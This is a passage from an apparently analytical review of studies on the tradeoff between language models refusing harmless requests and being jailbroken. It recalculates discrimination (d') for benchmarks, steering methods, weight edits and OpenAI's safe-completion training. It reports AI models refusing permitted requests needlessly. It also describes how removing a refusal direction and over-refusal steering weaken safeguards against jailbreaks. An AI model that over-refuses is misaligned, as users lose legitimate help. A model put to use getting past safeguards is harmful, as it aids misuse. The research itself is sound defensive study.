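| Innocent background | Q2: the user is training as a locksmith | Q3: the user is a criminology student |

Q2 and Q4 reveal the problem, because the background points one way and the consequences point the other. Wu and colleagues therefore report two rates. The jailbreak rate is the share of Q2 requests that a model answers, counting only groups in which it refused Q1. The over-refusal rate is the share of Q4 requests that it refuses, counting only groups in which it answered Q3. (The paper's appendix describes this second rate as the share that the model accepts, but this must be a slip, since the paper treats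 a high rate as a failure.)

Across the 12 models tested, those with fewer jailbreaks generally refused more harmless requests. The paper presents this as evidence of a consistent tradeoff caused by consequence-blindness. It does not calculate d'. The last two columns below are new calculations from the published rates, using 100% minus the jailbreak rate as H and the over-refusal rate as F. A lower c means the model refuses more readily.

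| Model | Jailbreak rate | Over-refusal rate | d' | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B | 17.9% | 64.6% | 0.55 | −0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0% | 42.7% | 0.96 | −0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.2% | 48.8% | 0.97 | −0.46 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.6% | 18.5% | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.1% | 26.7% | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 20.3% | 38.2% | 1.13 | −0.27 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 83.8% | 8.7% | 0.38 | 1.17 |
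| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 78.3% | 5.3% | 0.83 | 1.20 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67.6% | 9.3% | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| QwQ-32B | 65.4% | 9.3% | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 18.1% | 57.5% | 0.72 | −0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.8% | 46.2% | 1.06 | −0.43 |

Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B were about equally bad at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and differed mainly in their thresholds for refusing. Llama-3-8B refused most of the harmless requests, while Gemma-3-12B answered most of the harmful ones. Making Llama-3-8B more lenient would give it roughly Gemma-3-12B's problems. Much of the apparent tradeoff between models in the table is a similar difference in threshold.

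The values of d' are low compared with the 0.98 to 3.02 that Gupta and Tanwisuth found for open-weight models on other requests, partly because CB-Bench deliberately compares harmful requests that sound innocent with harmless ones that sound suspicious. A model that considered only the background would have a negative d' on this benchmark. All 12 values are positive, so these models took at least some account of consequences.

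The d' estimates are rough because each rate comes from at most 150 groups. This gives each d' a standard error of about 0.16 or more, so most of the differences between models could be due to chance. The way the paper selects groups probably also raises d'. Excluding groups in which a model answered Q1 removes harmful questions that it was less likely to refuse, and excluding those in which it refused Q3 removes harmless questions on topics that it was more likely to refuse.

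CB-Bench's definition of a mistake is also questionable. Q1 and Q2 contain the same question and differ only in the user's stated purpose. A model that refuses the burglar and helps the trainee locksmith fails the test, though many people would say it did the right thing. The low scores may partly reflect disagreement about such dual-use requests. When three human annotators rated the harmfulness of 100 responses on a five-point scale, their ratings were within one point of each other for only 61% of the responses.

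### Training models to consider consequences

Wu and colleagues first tried two prompts, one telling the model to consider safety and the other telling it to consider consequences. With the consequence prompt, the share of harmful StrongREJECT requests that Qwen2.5-7B answered fell from 35.3% to 6.3%, but the share of harmless XSTest questions it answered also fell, from 65.6% to 50.0%. For Mistral-7B, the share of harmless questions answered fell from 78.6% to 64.2%. They report that the consequence prompt raises compliance with harmless questions by about 10%, but this is relative to the safety prompt. Both prompts made the models refuse more harmless questions than they did with neither.

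The comparison between the two prompts is still the most direct evidence that thinking about consequences matters. Both models answered 4 to 5 percentage points more of the harmless questions with the consequence prompt than with the safety prompt. Attacks that reword a request persuasively also succeeded less often with the consequence prompt, 27.0% of the time instead of 35.0% for Qwen and 48.1% instead of 59.2% for Mistral. The consequence prompt had no consistent advantage against two other types of attack, which don't depend on making a request sound reasonable. This pattern is roughly what we would expect if the consequence prompt makes models look past a request's wording.

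The researchers then created CS-Chain-4k, a training set of 4,000 requests with answers that reason about consequences. They compared it with two controls that use the same pool of requests. One has general safety reasoning, and the other has the first control's answers without the reasoning. The table shows how the fine-tuned models did on the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench and the harmless questions in XSTest. The d' column is again a new calculation.

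| Model and training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless questions answered | d' |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 41.0% | 65.6% | 0.63 |
| Answers only | 19.3% | 68.7% | 1.35 |
| General safety reasoning | 22.1% | 68.4% | 1.25 |
| Consequence reasoning | 18.6% | 70.6% | 1.43 |
| Mistral-7B before training | 75.8% | 70.7% | −0.16 |
| Answers only | 6.9% | 41.9% | 1.28 |
| General safety reasoning | 22.2% | 62.4% | 1.08 |
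| Consequence reasoning | 15.9% | 67.9% | 1.46 |

Consequence training reduced both harmful answers and needless refusals in Qwen, as the theory predicts. In Mistral, it greatly reduced harmful answers but slightly increased needless refusals, lowering the share of harmless questions answered by 2.8 points from a baseline of 70.7%. This drop is difficult to interpret because untrained Mistral answered 78.6% of the same questions in the prompting experiment, 7.9 points above the baseline here.

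Mistral's d' rose sharply even though one of its error rates got worse. The exact values are only rough, since the harmful and harmless requests come from different benchmarks. Mistral's negative starting value only means that it refused a smaller share of SORRY-Bench than of the harmless half of XSTest. But all versions of a model faced the same requests, so comparing them is reasonable.

This comparison is evidence against the claim that missing reasoning causes over-refusal and jailbreaks. Training on answers alone produced about nine-tenths of the rise in d' in both models. Adding general safety reasoning lowered d' slightly. For Mistral, the answers-only version differed from the consequence version mainly in its threshold, which was much stricter.

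A simpler explanation may be that both models were trained on the kind of request they had been getting wrong. Of the 4,000 training requests, 1,600 were harmless but sounded alarming. The researchers generated half of these themselves, on topics such as ending computer processes and shooting targets in games, and they closely resemble XSTest questions. The remaining advantage of consequence reasoning might also be due to its training answers, which were written by a much larger model than the answers in the control sets.

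On CB-Bench itself, consequence training reduced jailbreaks but increased over-refusal. Qwen's jailbreak rate fell from 60.6% to 16.7%, while its over-refusal rate doubled from 26.0% to 53.2%. Mistral's jailbreak rate fell from 70.1% to 20.0%, and its over-refusal rate rose from 17.3% to 51.3%. Both models became much stricter, but they also became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, with d' rising from 0.37 to 0.89 for Qwen and from 0.42 to 0.81 for Mistral. If Qwen's threshold could be relaxed until it again answered 60.6% of the harmful requests, it would refuse about 12% of the harmless ones, fewer than half as many as before training. This estimate assumes equally wide normal distributions for harmful and harmless requests, and it extrapolates over a large shift in threshold.

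Of the three training sets, the consequence set gave the highest d' on CB-Bench. Training on answers alone gave 0.55 for Qwen and 0.71 for Mistral, and training on general safety reasoning gave 0.73 and 0.61. This result fits the theory better than those on the other benchmarks, but with so few requests, chance could explain the differences.

### Does reasoning improve refusal decisions?

Wu and colleagues report that reasoning models showed more consequence-blindness on CB-Bench than ordinary ones, mainly because they refused more harmless requests. For example, the Thinking version of Qwen3-30B refused 57.5% of the harmless requests, compared with 38.2% for the Instruct version, and the two were jailbroken about equally often. If models failed because they don't reason enough, those trained to reason should have done better.

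The distilled models don't fit this pattern. Developers make these by fine-tuning a smaller model to imitate the written reasoning of a larger one, in this case DeepSeek's R1. R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused far fewer harmless requests than Llama-3.1-8B, which was built from the same pretrained model, but it was jailbroken almost four times as often. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites other studies in which distilled reasoning models refused harmful requests less often than the models they started from. In the Qwen2.5-14B family, the distilled model had a higher d' than the ordinary one (0.86 versus 0.44) but also a higher jailbreak rate. Distillation changes a model in many ways, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning.

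*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* compared five reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same families. It scored each model by the share of harmful requests it refused minus the share of harmless requests it refused. Only DeepSeek R1 clearly beat its counterpart, by 17 percentage points. The reasoning versions of OpenAI's model and Qwen3-235B did clearly worse than their counterparts, by 36 and 22 points. The differences for QwQ-32B and Gemini were too small to show which version was better. The Qwen3 comparison is the most useful because both versions share a base model, and there the reasoning version refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. On 50 requests taken from ordinary conversations, the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models was small.

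The study also sorted 2,844 pieces of written reasoning by whether the model had treated the decision as difficult. When a model weighed both sides, it was right about 81% of harmful requests and 81% of harmless ones. When it assessed the request but treated the decision as obvious, it was right about 97% of harmless requests and only 61% of harmful ones. The paper calls this pattern a red flag, because a test using only harmless requests would miss the high error rate on harmful ones.

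It's less clear that weighing both sides leads to better judgment. The accuracy figures imply a d', which measures how well the models distinguished the two kinds of request, of about 1.8 when they treated the decision as difficult and 2.2 when they treated it as obvious. So they distinguished the requests at least as well when they treated the decision as obvious, though they leaned much further towards answering. The two sets of requests aren't directly comparable, however, because the models may have treated easy requests as obvious and deliberated mainly over hard ones. R1 also did much better than Qwen3-235B, even though it weighed both sides in 68% of its reasoning, compared with 85% for Qwen3-235B.

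Training may explain R1's advantage. R1 refused 85% of harmful requests, while a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it refused only 65%. Both refused 8% of harmless ones. The distilled model had learned to write similar, even longer reasoning but had not gone through R1's reinforcement learning. The study suggests that R1 benefited from a reward for harmlessness that covered both its reasoning and its answer. This is plausible, but R1 is also about twenty times as large, and other poorly performing models probably had reinforcement learning too.

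Robot planning shows a similar split between model families. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026), turning on reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's safety score by 37.4 points but lowered the scores of two Qwen3 models by 4.9 and 12.5 points. The share of workable plans changed in the same direction as safety for all three models, so some of the change in safety may reflect how well the models could plan.

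In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) ran four open-weight reasoning models with and without reasoning and sampled 32 answers to each request. The majority decision to answer or refuse stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the kind of request. Where it changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Three models tended to answer more of both kinds, and GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both.

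The models' decisions also seemed to be settled early. When Ri and colleagues cut off the reasoning after its first fifth and sampled several continuations, these nearly always led to the same decision. The researchers could often predict the decision from a model's internal state before it had written any reasoning. Adding safety reminders to the reasoning didn't make it more balanced. In Phi-4-Reasoning, reminders reduced harmful compliance from 47% to about 33% but raised needless refusals from 39% to more than 70%.

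Ri and colleagues also tested six training methods meant to improve safety reasoning. None of the 24 combinations of method and model reduced both harmful compliance and needless refusals, and they conclude that such training generally shifts models along the tradeoff between the two. But some combinations did improve discrimination. One method, RAPO, rewards a model for matching the depth of its safety analysis to the risk of the request. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, it cut harmful compliance from 70.6% to 17.7% and raised needless refusals from 21.2% to 49.9%. d' rose from 0.26 to 0.93, but needless refusals still increased because the model's threshold for answering became much stricter. RAPO also raised d' in Qwen3-8B, from 0.43 to 0.78. In the other two models, both errors increased and d' fell below zero.

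The study's four models are all of moderate size, and switching off reasoning in a model built to use it may produce unusual behaviour. Still, more reasoning often changes little, perhaps because these models rarely reason their way to a different decision. Only 15% to 34% of the reasoning samples swung between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards an answer, and most of those swings had no measurable effect on the decision. When a swing did have an effect, it nearly always moved the decision in the direction the text implied.

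## Internal signals for harm, refusal and truth

Ri and colleagues could often predict from a model's internal state whether it would refuse, before the model had written any reasoning. If the decision forms that early, the cause of over-refusal and jailbreaks may lie in how models represent requests internally. Several groups have looked for the cause there, but their explanations seem to conflict. One group attributes the problem to internal signals that are too separate, and another to signals that overlap too much.

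### How researchers find and alter a direction

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through dozens of layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. The list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a fixed weighted combination of the numbers, and some directions track something recognizable, such as whether a request is harmful.

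The simplest way to find a direction is to run the model on harmful and harmless requests, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction r. A request with activations x has the score x · r, which is calculated by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Researchers can steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction, which gives x + αr. They can also remove the direction, which gives x − (x · r)r. With only two activations, x = (3, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8), the score is 2.6. Adding 2r raises it to 4.6, and removing r leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has a score of 0.

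In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), chat models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but far fewer after the researchers removed a single direction. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions.

This kind of steering adds αr, which raises every request's score by the same α. Harmful and harmless requests stay equally far apart, so the model's judgment doesn't improve. At that layer, the effect is the same as moving the threshold. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that this holds for many directions. They extracted 11 from different kinds of refusal, such as refusals of hate speech and of requests with missing information. The directions were clearly distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular).

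Joad and colleagues then steered three models on 200 requests, chosen so that each model initially refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Steering along any of the 11 directions generally raised both refusal rates, often to nearly 100%. Accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%. It has to be 50% when a model refuses everything, but it also stayed near 50% under weaker steering. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example whether it expressed moral disapproval or confusion.

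### Linking the harm signal to the decision to answer

To raise d', an intervention has to affect harmful and harmless requests differently. In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose to do this by making the decision to answer depend on the model's own assessment of harm. They argue that models already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but don't use this information properly. If so, the missing link between assessment and decision is a shared deficit. Earlier work gives their argument some support. According to *Minionese* (2026), in 2025 Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and showed that a model may still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal.

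Zhang and colleagues studied 12 open-weight models with up to about 15 billion parameters. At each layer they trained two simple classifiers, one to separate harmless requests from harmful ones and one to separate answered requests from refused ones. Each classifier yields a direction, and in all 12 models the two directions were nearly perpendicular. The researchers concluded that the models treat the two decisions as independent.

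The angle is weaker evidence than it seems, because scores along two perpendicular directions can still be strongly correlated. Height and weight, for example, are plotted on perpendicular axes, yet taller people tend to weigh more. The angle also depends on the choice of requests. If a model answered every harmless request and refused every harmful one, both classifiers would be trained on the same labels and would find the same direction, so the angle would be zero. For this analysis, the researchers took their harmless requests from a collection designed to provoke needless refusals, so the wide angle may partly reflect the many mistakes the models made on these requests.

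The proposed fix could still work. A layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. Let v_a be the direction for answering and v_b the direction for harmlessness, and let σ_a and σ_b be the standard deviations of the scores along them. Zhang and colleagues look for a change Δ in the weights such that, for every input,

x(W + Δ)v_a = (σ_a/σ_b) · xWv_b.

The left side is the layer's new score for answering, and the right side is its old score for harmlessness, rescaled. The smallest change that achieves this is

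Δ = ((σ_a/σ_b)Wv_b − Wv_a)v_aᵀ.

This replaces the layer's previous contribution to the decision with its assessment of harm. The formula gives the new weights without any training. Because changing one layer alters the input to later ones, the researchers repeat the calculation up to 30 times and keep the version that does best on a validation set.

On average, the edit reduced harmful compliance by 18.5% and needless refusals by 22.0%. The models kept about 96% of their performance on six other tasks, though only 92% in school mathematics. Average F1, which here is highest when a model answers every harmless request and no others, rose from 0.56 to 0.77. But half of the test requests were harmless, so a program that answered everything would score 0.67. The best rival method averaged about 0.69. The test set was small, with 50 requests from each of four collections, and the edit had used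 other requests from the same collections.

Results on unfamiliar requests were much less consistent. The table shows how five of the models performed on the harmful and harmless parts of OR-Bench before and after the edit. The d' values are new calculations from the published rates.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | d' |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1% → 5.8% | 48.2% → 46.9% | 1.92 → 1.65 |
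| Mistral-7B | 48.7% → 17.3% | 7.3% → 37.3% | 1.49 → 1.27 |
| Phi-4 (4B) | 2.1% → 7.6% | 58.8% → 18.7% | 1.80 → 2.32 |
| Phi-4 (15B) | 4.0% → 3.8% | 72.7% → 53.4% | 1.15 → 1.69 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.4% → 3.1% | 40.3% → 51.9% | 1.95 → 1.83 |

Only two of the 12 models, the larger Phi-4 and Qwen3-4B, made fewer errors of both kinds after the edit. Average d' across all 12 rose only from 1.80 to 1.84. Mistral mostly became stricter, while the smaller Phi-4 became more lenient but better at telling the requests apart. Zhang and colleagues point out that benchmarks define harm differently, and that nearly half of OR-Bench's samples could count as harmful under other criteria. That makes the absolute values of d' doubtful, but it doesn't explain why the edit helped some models and not others.

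The study did not test the edit against attackers who adapt to it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the edit may create a new weakness, because an attacker who can disguise harm from the model's internal assessment would then also control whether the model answers.

### Cues for refusal in harmless phrases

A harm signal is only useful if it responds to harm. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that safety training teaches models to react to harmless parts of harmful requests. One training example asks for help making a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. When the model learns to refuse this request, the harmless phrases in it, such as "can you help me" and "create a video", can also become cues for refusal. The researchers call these cues refusal triggers.

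To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from each training request and keep the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. GPT-4o then rewrote the cleaned requests in three versions, each less similar to the original. Before safety training, a Llama 3 model with its safety behaviour removed refused 3.6% of the cleaned requests. After training on a mixture of harmful and ordinary requests, it refused 71.4% of the cleaned requests but only 45.4% of the least similar versions. The researchers also tested questions from Koala, a collection of ordinary dialogue, and found that the activations for questions the model refused were closer to those for the triggers than the activations for questions it answered.

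A model can refuse to help with a fake testimonial and still help with videos, so this interference would be avoidable. Xue and colleagues tried to prevent it by pairing the cleaned requests with helpful answers and using these pairs as the harmless half of the training data. They compared these 248 examples with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and with looser rewordings of the cleaned requests. The table gives the results for Llama 3, again with new calculations of d'.

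| Harmless training data | Koala questions refused | SORRY-Bench requests answered | d' |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alpaca | 57.2% | 1.4% | 2.03 |
| Cleaned requests | 21.1% | 8.0% | 2.21 |
| Rewordings with one element dropped | 54.6% | 3.5% | 1.70 |
| Rewordings with several elements dropped | 60.3% | 4.2% | 1.46 |

Xue and colleagues interpret the last three rows as an inherent tension, because less similar training data led to more needless refusals and fewer harmful answers. But d' also fell from 2.21 to 1.46. The looser rewordings made the model both stricter and worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so the rows don't lie on a single frontier. The cleaned requests gave only a slightly higher d' than Alpaca, so those two rows differ mostly in threshold.

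The advantage over Alpaca was much larger on technical questions. The model trained with Alpaca refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems and 99.1% of questions about database code, compared with 1.0% and 5.4% for the model trained with cleaned requests. But a model that refuses almost all school mathematics is a very weak baseline. Even with the new method, the model refused 59.2% of the hard harmless requests in OR-Bench, up from 16.8% before safety training. The paper says that its method brings refusals below the original level, but its results for ordinary fine-tuning don't show this on any benchmark.

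Xue and colleagues identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", a method that Souly and colleagues had found overstates harm. Xue and colleagues also did not measure the quality of the answers.

### Training a model to separate look-alike requests

If models confuse harmless requests with similar harmful ones, developers could teach them the difference before teaching them to refuse. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) call their version of this idea contrastive refinement in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*.

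Their diagnosis concerns how training on one request spills over to another. For any request, a gradient describes how each of the model's weights affects its output. If two requests have similar gradients, a change in weights that makes the model refuse one will tend to make it refuse the other. Lu and colleagues measure this with

K(x′, x) = ∇z(x′) ∇z(x)ᵀ,

where z(x) stands for the scores that the model assigns to possible next tokens after request x, and ∇z(x) for their gradients. They found high similarity between harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, and it stayed roughly constant throughout ordinary safety training. Refusals of both kinds rose together.

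Contrastive refinement adds a short stage before safety training. It adjusts the activations at a middle layer to move requests of the same kind closer together and requests of different kinds apart. For this stage, the researchers used 500 harmful requests and 250 harmless requests from XSTest that resemble harmful ones. They then gave the model standard safety training on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. One control had only the standard training, and another had the same training with the 250 XSTest requests added.

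| Model and training | Harmless OR-Bench requests answered | Harmless PHTest requests answered | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, standard | 72% | 75% | 72% |
| With look-alikes added | 69% | 75% | 77% |
| With contrastive refinement | 83% | 86% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 34% | 80% | 95% |
| With look-alikes added | 53% | 83% | 95% |
| With contrastive refinement | 71% | 91% | 94% |
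| Llama-3-8B, standard | 59% | 85% | 93% |
| With look-alikes added | 59% | 85% | 91% |
| With contrastive refinement | 85% | 90% | 91% |

All three models answered many more harmless requests, and their safety scores either improved or fell by at most two points. The new training stage used no data from either benchmark of harmless requests. These results are better evidence than LLM-VA's that a model has improved at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because the models started from the same point and most of their training was identical. The comparison is imperfect because the second control wasn't trained on the 500 additional harmful requests.

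The effect also grew with more passes through the contrastive data. On OKTest, another set of harmless requests that look harmful, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 75% of requests without the new stage, and 81%, 84%, 86% and 90% after one, two, three and five passes. Its safety score stayed between 80% and 82%. But its accuracy on easy science questions fell from 77% after one pass to 70% after five, and after five passes a judge model preferred its answers to the standard version's only 44.3% of the time.

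Lu and colleagues used three passes for this model, which avoided most of that loss. Discrimination improved on these tests, but larger models still lost some performance. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%, and the judge preferred its answers 46.0% of the time.

The paper also offers a proof that pushing activations apart must reduce K, but the proof contains an error. It shows that two quantities are each no larger than a third, then concludes that the first is no larger than the second. The case for the mechanism therefore depends on the measured drop in K, which comes from 25 requests of each kind.

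Lu and colleagues also challenge LLM-VA's assumption that models already separate harmful requests from harmless look-alikes. When they sorted activations into two clusters, the clusters matched the true labels at most 76% of the time. This doesn't disprove the assumption, because clustering finds the largest differences between requests, which may not relate to harm. A classifier trained on the labels, like the ones Zhang and colleagues used, might find a smaller difference that tracks harm. Lu and colleagues' safety tests included some common jailbreak prompts, but no attacks designed against their method.

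### Why a shared component can create a tradeoff

*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) reports a conflict between truthfulness and refusal. Two existing methods for making models more truthful both improved the factual accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct but also made it comply with more harmful requests.

They then trained a small addition to the model on false answers to TruthfulQA questions to get a direction for hallucination, the production of false statements. Steering the model away from this direction should make it more truthful. The table shows the results as they steered harder. A safety classifier judged whether responses to the two sets of harmful requests were unsafe.

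| Steering strength | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe responses, AdvBench | Unsafe responses, StrongREJECT |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Mild steering had little effect on refusal or accuracy, and almost all of the gain in accuracy came at strengths that badly weakened refusal. Strong steering can disrupt a model in many ways, and the researchers did not report a comparison with equally strong steering in a random direction. But the model can't simply have broken down, because its accuracy kept rising.

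To find the cause, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. They switched off one head at a time and called it a hallucination head if this reduced the probability of a false answer more than that of a true one. They identified refusal heads the same way, by comparing refusals with harmful answers, and found that many heads belonged to both groups. Disabling the top 20 of these made the model comply with more harmful requests.

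This diagnosis and that of Zhang and colleagues could both be right about the same model, even though they sound like opposites, because they concern different pairs of signals. One fault is a missing connection between the model's assessment of harm and its decision to answer, which should depend on that assessment. The other is a connection between the model's tendency to state falsehoods and whether it refuses, when the two should be unrelated.

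A shared component affects two behaviours, and changing it improves both only if both need the same change. It is not a shared deficit, because nothing is missing. Suppose a head pushes the model 2 units towards a false answer and 3 units towards refusing harmful requests. Halving the head's output removes 1 unit of the push towards falsehood but also 1.5 units of the push towards refusal. If the head had pushed towards complying with harmful requests instead, halving its output would have helped with both.

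The conflict arises only when researchers have to adjust the head as a whole. If its output contains separate features for the two functions, they can change one without changing the other. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They selected features related to refusal but not to hallucination. Then, while fine-tuning the model on common-sense questions, they removed the part of each update that would have altered those features.

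With ordinary fine-tuning of the same kind, the share of unsafe responses on AdvBench rose from 0.8% to 2.9%. With the protected features, it was 0.6%, and accuracy on the common-sense questions was slightly higher (82.7% versus 80.8%). When the researchers added harmful examples to the training data, unsafe responses reached 55.2% with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.0% with protection. Protecting randomly chosen features instead gave 40.0%, so the choice of features mattered.

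This suggests that much of the damage to refusal is avoidable interference. The researchers didn't report TruthfulQA results for the protected models, so the original conflict with truthfulness may remain. They also didn't measure over-refusal, and a model that had become more inclined to refuse everything could have produced the same safety results.

### Less over-refusal, weaker resistance to jailbreaks

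Tests of these fixes mainly used requests from fixed collections. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé examined whether steering against over-refusal has side effects that such tests miss. They applied five steering methods to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, then measured the models' general abilities and their responses to plainly worded harmful requests, with and without published jailbreak prompts.

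One of the methods, partial orthogonalization, is meant to preserve justified refusals. It finds one direction that separates harmless requests that look harmful from ordinary requests, and another that separates harmful requests from ordinary ones. It subtracts some or all of the part of the first direction that points along the second, then removes what is left from the model's activations. The table shows the results before and after. The d' values are new, and they are approximate because they count every safe response to a harmful request as a refusal.

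| Model | Look-alikes answered | Safe responses, plain requests | Safe responses, jailbreaks | d', plain requests | d', jailbreaks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 93% | 97% → 94% | 55% → 30% | 2.9 → 3.0 | 1.1 → 1.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84% → 91% | 88% → 93% | 60% → 48% | 2.2 → 2.8 | 1.2 → 1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 96% | 95% → 96% | 92% → 83% | 2.1 → 3.5 | 1.9 → 2.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 72% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 50% | 1.7 → 2.3 | 0.6 → 0.6 |

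On plain requests, the method reduced over-refusal in all four models and improved safety in three. But it shifted risk to jailbreaks, to which all four models became more vulnerable. In three models, d' for jailbreaks hardly changed, so the method did little more than make them more lenient towards these attacks. The exception, Llama-3.2-3B, also became better at telling jailbreaks from harmless look-alikes.

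Resistance to jailbreaks also fell with the other methods. The drop was 5 to 30 percentage points across all 20 combinations of method and model. Including refusals of harmful requests in the examples used to find the direction did not prevent this. Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength by comparing responses to look-alikes and plain harmful requests, which would not have revealed the loss of jailbreak resistance.

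One possible explanation comes from the models' activations. At a late layer, harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt were much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests were. Steering that makes a model more willing to answer requests near the harmless ones would therefore also make it more willing to answer harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt.

The models mostly kept their general abilities in these tests, but this result also depends on what is measured. Lu and colleagues tested partial orthogonalization under another name, together with a second adjustment that strengthens justified refusals. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced over-refusal about as much as contrastive refinement did, but a judge model rated its answers better than the standard version's only 35.7% of the time, compared with 45.8% for contrastive refinement. Goyal and Daumé measured fluency and accuracy, which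 can stay high while answers become less useful.

Their results don't show that every internal fix must weaken resistance to jailbreaks. They did not test LLM-VA's weight changes or contrastive refinement, and their finding that jailbroken requests resemble harmless ones may depend on where they read the activations, which was at the last token before the response. Zhao and colleagues saw a harmfulness signal survive jailbreaks at an earlier position, the end of the user's instruction. A fix that relied on that signal might resist such attacks better, unless attackers learned to disguise it too.

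## Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

LLM-VA, contrastive refinement and training on consequences all try to help a model choose correctly between answering and refusing. In August 2025, OpenAI argued that the choice itself is part of the problem. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, which describes a training method OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, illustrates this with two requests for the specifications of a circuit that would set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The first reads like an engineering exercise, and OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered it in full. The second sounds slightly more suspicious, and o3 refused it entirely.

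An answer to either request would be equally useful to someone planning harm. A model that can only comply or refuse has no good response to dual-use requests like these. If it complies, it may give a criminal usable instructions, and if it refuses, it turns away someone with a fireworks display to set up. OpenAI claims that a model can be both safer and more helpful if it has a third option, a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous detail. On this account, the binary choice is a shared deficit, and the model lacks a kind of response rather than better judgment about users.

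### How safe-completion training works

The method builds on deliberative alignment and, like it, starts by fine-tuning a model on reasoning that applies OpenAI's policies. The model learns to answer harmless requests directly. If the content is restricted but not forbidden, it learns to give a safe completion, which offers general guidance without operational detail. If it can't safely fulfil any part of a request, it learns to decline, briefly explain why and suggest alternatives.

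In the reinforcement learning stage, earlier training had rewarded a model for refusing when it should. The new method scores the content of the response. A reward model rates its safety s and its helpfulness h, each from 0 to 1, and multiplies them:

r = h · s.

A response that follows the policy has s = 1, a severe or definite violation has s = 0, and borderline violations fall in between. A response can score well on helpfulness by doing what the user asked, offering a relevant alternative, or explaining a refusal well.

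Suppose a full but unsafe answer has h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a safe partial answer has h = 0.6 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the partial answer. If the reward were s alone, the refusal and the partial answer would both earn 1. If it were the sum of the two scores, the unsafe answer would earn 1, nearly as much as the refusal's 1.1.

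The stated aim is to maximize helpfulness within the limits of the policy, but multiplying helpfulness by safety doesn't strictly enforce those limits. An answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.8 mildly violates the policy and earns 0.72, more than the safe partial answer. Adding a risky detail raises the reward whenever it increases helpfulness by a larger factor than it reduces safety. How often that happens depends on how much the reward model lowers the safety scores of borderline answers.

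OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour. Previously, the model had to refuse any request that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. The model must now consider whether its response would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, it may describe common car-theft tactics in broad terms. The user's intent matters only if they openly state a wish to do harm, in which case the model should refuse even general information that it could give to other people.

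### Results in OpenAI's experiments

OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training. They had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, and were meant to differ only in the method of safety training. OpenAI also compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. That comparison is closer to what users experience, but the two models differ in many other ways.

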